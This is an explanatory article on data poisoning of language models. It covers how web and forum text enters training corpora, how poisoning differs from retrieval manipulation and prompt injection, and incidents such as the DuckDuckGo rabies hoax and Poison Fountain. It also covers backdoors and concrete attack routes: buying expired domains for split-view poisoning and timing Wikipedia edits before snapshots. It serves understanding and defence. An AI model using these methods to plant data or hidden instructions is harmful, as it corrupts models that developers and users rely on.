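# Data poisoning of language models trained on web and social media text, and how it differs from hacking

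## How language models are trained on text from the web

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are exposed to it because developers train them on trillions of words from the open web. Strangers wrote most of this text, and no team could read it all. Someone may therefore be able to influence a model just by publishing text, if that text ends up in the training data.

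### Tokens and training steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's basic task as producing a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Many other tasks can be expressed this way. For example, if a text consists of an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", the most probable continuation is the translation.

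The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them. At each step, the training software runs real text through the model and computes a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have reduced the penalty, and moves the parameter a little in that direction.

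A toy case shows the effect of repetition. Suppose a model has only three possible endings for "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is ...", and starts with probabilities of 60 percent for "white", 30 percent for "red" and 10 percent for "green". Each word has a score s, and its probability is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the three words. The training text contains the sentence "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is green." With the penalty −log p, a training step raises the score of the word that appeared by η(1 − p) and lowers the score of each other word by η times that word's own probability. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η at 0.5, three steps on the same sentence have this result:

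| Steps on the sentence | "white" | "red" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 34% | 24% | 42% |

"Green" has gone from the least likely ending to the most likely. The calculation does not use the real colour of the lighthouse. If other pages have "white" in the same place, training on them lowers the probability of "green" again, so the final value depends on how often each version occurs and on what else the model has learned about lighthouses.

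In a real model each sentence counts for much less. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an open model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. Each training step for the smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged the adjustments over about 4 million tokens, so the main run of 5.93 trillion tokens took roughly 1.5 million steps. A sentence of eight tokens makes up about two millionths of the text used in one step. Repetition still matters at this scale, and developers use it on purpose. The Olmo 3 team repeated the web pages it rated highest up to seven times.

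### From pretraining to post-training

Developers train a model in stages, and outsiders can influence some stages more than others. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers released the data and code for every stage.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, called a corpus. This stage took over 90 percent of the computing used for the Olmo 3 base model. A shorter stage, midtraining, then used 100 billion tokens of better-rated web text, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The last stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, from a mix with many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

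Post-training turns the base model into one. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the base model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training software rewards the good ones. For the first release of the 32-billion-parameter model, training the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

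Text that a member of the public publishes on the web can end up in a language model's pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can use websites only as any visitor does, has no access to the developer's code, data or parameters, and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. Other people decide what enters the corpus, so the attacker's influence depends on chance.

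Outsiders can also get text into midtraining data, though developers choose that data more carefully. In Olmo 3, 22.5 percent of the midtraining tokens came from a high-quality selection of crawled web pages, and smaller shares came from rewritten Reddit discussions and Wikipedia passages. Post-training data is much harder for outsiders to influence. The Olmo 3 team assembled its own post-training datasets, with selected prompts and many machine-written answers. An outsider would have to add text indirectly, such as through a public dataset that the developer adopts or conversations that a chatbot company keeps for training.

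### What a modern corpus contains

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has grown since 2007. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but Penedo and colleagues point out that few groups have the resources and expertise to crawl at this scale. Many corpus builders therefore start with Common Crawl, then extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates. This process is called curation.

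Two open corpora, FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, and DCLM, which a research collaboration built to compare data selection methods, take all their text from Common Crawl. FineWeb held 15 trillion tokens at its release in 2024, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its size as more than 18.5 trillion. Dolma 3, the open pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, mixes several sources. The first column of figures below gives each source's share of the documents available to the team, calculated from counts published by Ettinger and colleagues. The second gives its share of the tokens in the final training mix.

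| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of available documents | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.56% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.04% | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% |

The two figures for Common Crawl differ partly because web pages in the available pool average only about 840 tokens, while the academic PDFs average about 9,600, so a small number of PDFs carries a lot of text. The team also used more of some sources and less of others. The 97 percent figure is the relevant one for estimating how many pages an attacker might hope to influence. Web text made up 76 percent of the training, or nearly 79 percent with the mathematical pages, which also come from Common Crawl.

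Wikipedia is the best-known example of a website that anyone can edit. Its share is tiny on either measure, and it makes up less than 0.1% of the available documents.

These proportions are still current. *SwaFlow* (2026), which introduces a suite of open models for research, uses the Dolma 3 mix, which is 76.07 percent Common Crawl. Developers of commercial models often treat their choice of data as a trade secret. The developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral kept their pretraining data private, even though anyone can download the models' parameters. Web text is probably important to commercial models too, but outsiders cannot check the percentages.

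The crawled portion also has no common editor or owner. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined a cleaned sample of Common Crawl with 200 billion tokens. They counted about 18,500 website domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer, which is too many for any developer to vet one at a time.

### Posts, comments and forums

Much of this text comes from private individuals. Wettig and colleagues sorted their sample by format and found that personal blogs made up 22.9 percent of the tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums, including Reddit and the comments under news articles, made up 8.3 percent, user reviews 1.9 percent, and question-and-answer forums 0.8 percent. Together these make up about a third of the sample. The figures are approximate because a small model assigned the labels. On the clearer cases, its labels matched those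 of the much larger model it was trained to imitate about 92 percent of the time.

The share of text from comments and forums also depends on which filter the developer uses. It rose to 12.4 percent of the selected tokens when Wettig and colleagues applied the quality filter from DCLM, and fell to 4.4 percent with a FineWeb filter that selects for educational value.

Ordinary crawling is only one source of such text, and it is incomplete because many sites block crawlers or forbid them in their terms. Reddit, a collection of user-run forums where readers vote posts up or down, has supplied training data in several other ways. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. For GPT-3, it filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained partly on that corpus. A few votes could therefore help a page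 get into GPT-2's training set and influence which pages the GPT-3 filter kept. The Olmo 3 team took posts and comments from Reddit forums on academic subjects, had another model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions, and drew 5.9 percent of its midtraining tokens from the result.

Platforms also sell access to their text. Google pays Reddit roughly $60 million a year, according to *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* on the investment website Insider Monkey. In July 2026 the Spanish outlet Qué! reported in *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* that Reddit was debating whether to renew, because AI answers in Google's search results were taking away its visitors. Investors had hoped for more such contracts, and Reddit's share price fell 21 percent, the worst fall in the company's history, after an earnings report that announced no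 new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Quarterly sales were $805 million, mostly from advertising, so the Google money comes to less than 2 percent of revenue. Reddit could afford to lose it, and the supply of licensed forum text is less certain than it seemed when the early deals were made.

Some companies need no licence because they own the platform. Meta told European users in 2025 that it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and X's privacy policy has allowed training on public posts since 2023. Blocking outside crawlers does not keep a post out of a model trained by the platform's owner. For poisoning, how a company obtains the text matters less than who can write it, and in each case anyone with an account can contribute.

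### From spam filters to web-scale corpora

Attacks on learning systems predate large language models, and the first targets were email filters. A Bayesian spam filter estimates how likely each word is to occur in spam and in legitimate mail, and it updates those estimates as the user marks messages. Spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words. Often they were only trying to get past a filter that had already learned its estimates, which is evasion rather than poisoning. At a 2004 conference at MIT, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that this could be very hard, since only 0.04 percent of messages with added random words got through.

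Padding could do a different kind of harm if the user then trained the filter on the padded messages, because the filter would start to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, tested this in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing. Precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. But Lowd and Meek reported in 2005 that retraining a filter defeated the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained poisoned messages.

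Researchers soon began to study these attacks more generally. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that alter what a system learns from attacks that probe a trained system. In 2012, Battista Biggio and colleagues studied attacks on support vector machines, which sort examples into two groups by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Spammers had mostly guessed which words would be useful, but Biggio's group calculated how a new training example would move the boundary and used this to construct examples that would increase the classifier's errors.

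Such an attacker still needed a way to get examples into the training set, which web-scale corpora made easier. In work first circulated in 2023 and summarised by Graf and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two practical ways to do this: editing Wikipedia and buying expired web domains that published datasets still pointed to. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of language models directly and found that some of the effects outlasted later training.

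Graf and colleagues object that this early work left much of the problem unstudied. Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern corpus, and neither study followed poisoned text through the extraction and filtering that determine what a model is trained on. Their own experiments concern comments on ordinary web pages, the kind that Common Crawl collects by the billion.

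## What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning is placing or altering training data, without the developer's agreement, in order to change what a model learns. Developers constantly add and alter training data for the same purpose. They filter out spam, repeat the pages they rate highly and write example answers. Nobody calls this poisoning, because the developer wants the change. Researchers who poison their own models are imitating an outsider who acts without the developer's agreement.

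The definition covers attempts as well as successes. A person can publish text intended to poison a model and fail because no crawler collects it, a filter removes it or the training data contains too little of it to change the model. Proving success requires evidence that a developer trained a model on the text and that the model behaves differently as a result. Nobody has produced that evidence for the best-known public cases of 2026.

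### Changing the model or changing what it reads

Training a language model on data D produces parameters θ. The trained model gives each possible answer a probability p_θ(answer | question, context), where the context is everything besides the question that the model receives as input while answering. If an attacker adds poisoned documents to D, training produces different parameters, θ′. The poisoning has worked if the attacker's preferred answer is more probable under θ′ than under θ for the same question and context.

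Many chatbots and search engines also use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages and puts their text into the context before the model answers. In retrieval manipulation, someone plants a page for the software to find, which can change the answer without changing the model's parameters θ. Prompt injection also works through the context, but the attacker hides a command in a web page, email or document, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. A planted page that calls a certain hotel the best in town is retrieval manipulation. If the page also hides an order to recommend that hotel whatever the user asks, it is prompt injection as well.

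| | What the outsider changes | Effect on the parameters | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Training gives them different values | When further training removes it, or the developer replaces the model |
| Retrieval manipulation | A page that the software fetches | None | When the software stops fetching the page |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in text that the model reads | None | When the text leaves the context |

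A user can roughly test whether a model's odd answer came from a fetched web page or from training by switching off web search, starting a new conversation and asking the question again. If the odd answer disappears, it probably came from a fetched page. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, although only a comparison with a model trained without the suspect text would show whether that text was responsible.

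### The DuckDuckGo hoax

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed some users an answer saying that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer came from Search Assist, a feature that writes short replies to search queries. It cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

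The story started on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims and treat them as fact. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported that the forum had 45,000 members within months of its creation in January, and described its mission as feeding AI models false claims to show how readily they repeat them.

The evidence points to retrieval, rather than training, as the source of the false answer. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The false answer had two such links. Some accounts blamed training instead. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributed the answer partly to poisoned training data, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’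 AI systems* (2026) reported that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts.

The dates also make training an unlikely explanation. The hoax put Trump's death on June 7, and the press was reporting the false answer by June 25. Dellinger (2026) points out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. One of those companies would have had to collect the story, train on it and release the new model in less than three weeks. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The quick fix also suggests that the fault was in a fetched page, but this is weaker evidence because a company can also block an answer that a model has learned.

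There is no evidence that any model was trained on the hoax, so the DuckDuckGo answer counts as retrieval manipulation. The posts could still enter a training corpus later, because they are public and Reddit sells access to its text. News stories about the episode could too, and most of them say the claim is false.

### Companies that seed Reddit threads

Businesses have a commercial reason to try something similar. Reddit is one of the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A favourable thread there may end up in many chatbot answers.

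Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies selling these treatments were covertly posting there to influence chatbots. Marketers call this practice answer engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting pages to rank highly in search results.

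The moderators explained the posts by saying that AI search engines "increasingly pull answers from Reddit". This describes retrieval, and they gave no evidence that a chatbot was trained on the posts. Their account is also the main evidence that the companies were behind the posts.

A company that wants to influence answers may find it easier to do so through retrieval than through training data. Koebler also covered research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were enough to make AI agents produce spam or scam content fairly consistently. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, similarly reported that AI search systems relied more on text from ordinary users than on vetted sources. Thirteen words would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus, but they may be most of the information the model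 has in context for a single answer.

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. People can poison data for profit, politics or protest, so the test is whether they wrote the text to influence a model and meant it for training, whatever their motive. Companies that seed Reddit to steer chatbots probably do not care how their posts reach an answer, so it is reasonable to count those posts as poisoned data if a developer later trains on them. An advertisement written for human readers would not count, even if a model learned the same slogan from it.

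### Toxic data and tampered data

In the strict sense, only tampered data counts as poisoning. Tampered data is text that someone wrote or changed so that a model would learn from it. Toxic data is bad text that nobody aimed at a model, such as hateful posts, spam, mistakes and low-quality writing, some of which can also reduce a model's abilities.

The author's intent does not change a sentence's effect in training. In the lighthouse example, the sentence "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is green" changes the model's probabilities by the same amount whether its author was lying, joking or misremembering.

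One could argue that intent should not be part of the definition, because a corpus does not record why anyone wrote anything, and a developer who only wants to remove bad text may not need to know. But intent does matter for predicting what will happen next. Someone targeting a model can choose wording for its effect, repeat it on many sites and change it when a filter starts to catch it. People who are merely mistaken do none of this. A filter that works well on accidentally bad text may therefore fail against an attacker.

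Whether a text is poisoned can depend on how it got into the corpus as well as on what it says. Many people sincerely believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that reads this claim often enough may learn to repeat it. This is an honest error rather than poisoning, although honest errors can do more harm than planted ones. The same words would be poisoning if someone copied them onto a thousand pages so that models would learn the claim.

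Poisoned text does not have to be false. A company could fill forums with accurate praise of a product and leave out its known faults, so that a model learns a one-sided picture from true statements. Some tampered text makes no factual claims, such as certain works that rights holders alter to spoil them for training. Novels and satire contain many false statements but are not poisoning, because nobody wrote those statements for a model. State propaganda networks that publish articles for crawlers to collect are closer to poisoning, because they are trying to reach the models themselves.

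### Protest projects

Some opponents of AI say openly that they want to poison it. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned datasets in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers may follow them. The project's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A person involved said that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

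Poison Fountain is clearly an attempt at data poisoning, since its organisers want models to train on the data and get worse. When Landymore wrote about it, a week after the launch, nobody knew how many site owners would take part or whether companies could easily filter the material out. The coverage identified no model that had trained on the data, so it doesn't show whether the attempt has worked.

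The aims of r/poisonai are less clear. Its members want AI systems to repeat their nonsense, so the posts are attempted poisoning if they are also meant to end up in training data. But much of the forum is a shared joke. One post announced that American regulators had reclassified vanilla soy lattes as three bean soup. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the forum "because it is clearly satire". That may be a sensible moderation policy, since human readers will usually get the joke, but a model trained on the posts might repeat their claims as fact. An author can also intend a post as both satire and poisoning.

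Ford thought AI companies would put up with some of this material. Reddit also provides grammar, vocabulary and jargon in text written by people, and one forum of nonsense does not make the rest of the site useless for training. This seems plausible, and it means that text meant to poison a model can end up in a corpus that is still worth using.

### Gambling spam in the vocabulary of commercial models

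Spam can affect a model without anyone meaning it to. A well-documented example involves the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which it divides text. Developers usually build this list before training the model, using byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is common in the sample.

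Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-4o and several later models. Six experts labelled every Chinese token of more than two characters and classed 773 of them, or 46.6 percent, as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. Their definition of pollution was broad enough to include phrases such as "watch online", but gambling and adult content alone made up about 41 percent of these tokens. The group found no polluted tokens in the vocabulary of the older GPT-4 and only 17, or 0.17 percent, in that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

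The polluted tokens caused errors in GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to explain ordinary long Chinese tokens and polluted ones, its accuracy was 88 percent on the ordinary tokens and 44 percent on the polluted ones. When they asked it to repeat a token, its accuracy was 96 percent on the ordinary tokens and 54 percent on the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary had no polluted tokens, repeated every phrase correctly.

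This shows that the text used to build the vocabulary contained a lot of spam. It does not by itself show that the model was trained on the same text, because a developer can build the vocabulary from one sample and pretrain the model on a different corpus. *Problematic Tokens* (2024), an earlier study of GPT-4o, attributes the bias to such a mismatch. A phrase that is common in the vocabulary sample and rare in the pretraining corpus gets its own token, but the model is trained on too few examples to learn how to use it.

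Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the post-training data. They found that a model given one polluted token tends to answer with others. It could have learned this from pages where the phrases occur together, like a Chinese news page in the public corpus mC4 that had one gambling phrase 67 times around its normal content. This tendency is indirect evidence that the model trained on some of the spam, which is stronger evidence than anyone has offered for the Reddit cases.

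They also tried to estimate how much spam the training data contained. Byte-pair encoding tends to create common tokens first, so a token's position i in the vocabulary gives a rough idea of its frequency. They fitted this relationship on open corpora as frequency = e^a × i^b, where a and b are constants and b is negative. From the position of a token for one adult film actress's name, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining data. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate, the name appeared at position 181,497 of the new vocabulary, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's. In a test on mC4, though, the method estimated overall pollution at 3.13 percent when the measured figure was 2.14 percent. OpenAI has not released the training data, so the 0.5 percent figure remains a guess, as the group acknowledges.

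The spammers were presumably trying to attract gamblers and other customers, so this is toxic data and not poisoning. But planting text to distort a vocabulary should count as poisoning, even though a vocabulary is not a set of parameters and training the model does not change it. The definition should therefore require a lasting change in the system that the developer builds from the data, which in most attacks is a change in the parameters.

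### Backdoors and general shifts

A successful poisoning attack can change a model's behaviour broadly or only in specific circumstances. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an unusual word in the question. In the earlier notation, θ′ and θ give nearly the same answers to questions without the trigger and very different answers to questions with it. Poison Fountain's organisers are instead aiming for a general shift, which needs no trigger, because they want models to write worse code for everybody.

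Suppose an attacker gets a model to answer that the Orrin Bay lighthouse is green. If the model gives this answer to anyone who asks about the lighthouse, it has learned a false fact. An ordinary question would reveal the change, but few people will ask, so it may go unnoticed for a long time. If the model answers "white" unless the question also contains an unrelated trigger word, it has a backdoor, and testers could ask about the lighthouse many times without finding it. Experimenters therefore measure the attack success rate with the trigger and check the model's behaviour without it.

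The polluted Chinese tokens are a little like backdoor triggers, since an unusual string causes strange output in a model that otherwise works normally. But nobody chose these strings or their output, as an attacker planting a backdoor would.

### When toxic text is useful

Developers often filter hateful and abusive text out of pretraining data because they assume a model will imitate its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) tested whether this is always wise. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

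The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. They gave the models an instruction to be respectful, trained them on example answers, or trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They also used steering, which leaves the parameters alone. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, then pushes the activity away from that direction while the model writes. An automatic rating tool scored the output from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for more toxic text. These are the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups:

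| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference was small for training on example answers and large for steering. Steered models were least toxic when about 10 percent of their training data was 4chan text. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without any.

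Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j, where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. Entanglement ranges from 0, when the concept's direction overlaps with no other, to 1, when the concept shares its direction with another. When entanglement is high, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity also recognised toxic text slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

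Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. It raised the average prediction penalty from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model trained on 10 percent 4chan text, and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's penalty only to 2.65 and still gave it a lower ToxiGen score than the strongly steered clean model. On a second set of prompts, however, the strongly steered clean model did better, scoring 13.3 against 20.1.

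The experiment is good evidence that toxic text is not always poison. The effect depended on the amount of toxic text and on what the developers did afterwards. Someone who flooded the web with abuse to spoil a model could even make it easier to detoxify. But the models were small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 5.93 trillion for the main run of the smaller Olmo 3, so the best share of toxic text for a large model could be very different. The toxic text also came from 4chan users writing for one another, so the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from tampered text, whose author may have designed it to survive post-training.

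## How tampered text gets from a web page into a training set

Tampered text can change a model only if it reaches the training set, and most text on the web never does, because crawlers miss it or curation discards it. An attacker can't control the crawler or the curation but can choose where and when to publish. Researchers have studied four ways to exploit this: taking over web addresses that a dataset already lists, editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it, commenting on other people's pages, and buying advertisements.

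### From publication to corpus

Suppose someone posts "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is green" as a comment under an article on a travel blog. A crawler must first find the page. Common Crawl's crawler skips pages that a site's owner has closed to it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. It gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, meaning that few links separate them from the rest of the web, so a well-connected blog has a better chance than an obscure one. The crawler may still miss the article, since the archive is a sample of the web and does not generally include whole sites, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

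Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl took about two weeks and collected 2.10 billion pages (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 479 million of the addresses were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the other three quarters before, so text that someone adds to an old page can also get into the archive.

Next, software extracts the main text from the page's code and drops menus, footers and similar material. It may keep the comment or drop it with the rest. The extracted text then goes through filters, and Ettinger and colleagues published the counts for Dolma 3, which they built from 104 Common Crawl archives ending in December 2024:

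| Stage in Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Fewer than 4 percent of the documents were left at the end. The rule-based filters remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies the language, and the Dolma 3 team kept only English. These filters mostly keep or remove whole documents, so the lighthouse comment usually stays or goes with the article above it. If the article is in Portuguese, an English comment will probably be removed with it.

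Many of the duplicates come from repeated crawls of the same page. When the Dolma 3 team found a group of near-identical documents, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. So if someone comments on an old article between two crawls, the version with the comment may replace the version without it. Removing duplicates works against an attacker who puts the same page on a thousand sites, but it works less well against one who puts the same sentence under a thousand different articles, because those documents differ in everything else.

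A second classifier scores each page for quality. The Dolma 3 team sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. In one example from the paper, the team drops the lowest-rated 40 percent of pages. Because the team repeats the highest-rated pages, a comment under a highly rated article could appear several times in the training data.

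Other developers arrange these steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus whose builders removed exact copies before they applied a spam blocklist, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Some developers also have another model rewrite pages before training. None of the standard filters checks whether a page's factual claims are true.

### Split-view poisoning

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train a model on the images has to download them. Publishers release lists because storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. But months or years can pass between when the publisher looks at an image and when someone downloads it.

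Split-view poisoning exploits this delay. Suppose the dataset lists a web address with a caption for the image the publisher found there. An attacker who gains control of the address can replace the image, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the original caption. As long as the attacker keeps control of the address, they don't need to know when people will download the dataset.

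The easiest way to gain control of part of a dataset is to buy an expired domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how often this was possible in ten datasets. At July 2023 domain prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains had hosted 6.48 percent of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71 percent in LAION-400M, from 2021. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of about 0.1 percent of it for less than $1,000.

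To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the group bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. The domains returned only error messages, so the group did not poison any data. The group counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To see whether someone had already done this, the group also checked two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. It found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements, but no evidence of a real attack.

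The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly gives a different code. The publisher adds each image's hash to the list, and the downloading software discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the most popular downloading tool gained an optional hash check.

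However, a strict check can discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though websites had probably just resized or recompressed many of them. This helps explain why the check is optional, and why three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

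For text, the problem is smaller than these figures suggest. Carlini and colleagues measured image datasets, whereas corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma 3 contain the text itself rather than links to it, so buying a domain after a corpus is released doesn't change its contents. The new owner could still publish text for the next crawl to collect, but that text would have to pass the filters like any other page.

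### Frontrunning

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training set. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead offers them periodic snapshots of all its articles. If an article contains a false edit when it is copied for a snapshot, the edit stays in that snapshot even after editors correct the live page. Frontrunning means timing a false edit so that it is copied before editors undo it.

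When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, the site saved snapshots of its articles on the 1st and 20th of every month, in a predictable order. They compared past snapshots with 18 months of edits to see how often a well-timed edit would have lasted long enough to appear in a snapshot. About 32 percent of the corrections they identified came more than an hour after the edit. Allowing for errors in the timing, they estimated that an attacker could have inserted false edits into the snapshots of 6.5 percent of articles.

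The researchers made no edits, and they did not expect anyone to reach 6.5 percent, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But the estimate allowed only one attempt per article. The figure is more useful as a rough chance that a single edit would succeed than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could poison.

An edit that gets into a snapshot can stay in training data for a long time. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, more than two years before Olmo 3 came out. Any false statement in that snapshot was still in the corpus, even if editors had quickly removed it from the website.

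Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. One was to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5 percent of them from a randomly timed edit. The other was to hold each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report that it adopted either remedy.

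The 6.5 percent figure describes a system that Wikimedia is replacing. In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish a new type of export, reduce the snapshots to one a month and mark the old article files as deprecated, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*. The new files come from a different data pipeline, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives reliable service as a reason for the move, without mentioning poisoning. An attacker might find the new system easier or harder to predict.

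### Comments on other people's pages

Both these attacks depend on knowing which pages a dataset will include. Comments on ordinary websites get into a dataset only by chance, and Graf and colleagues devised a method called HalfLife to estimate how often this happens.

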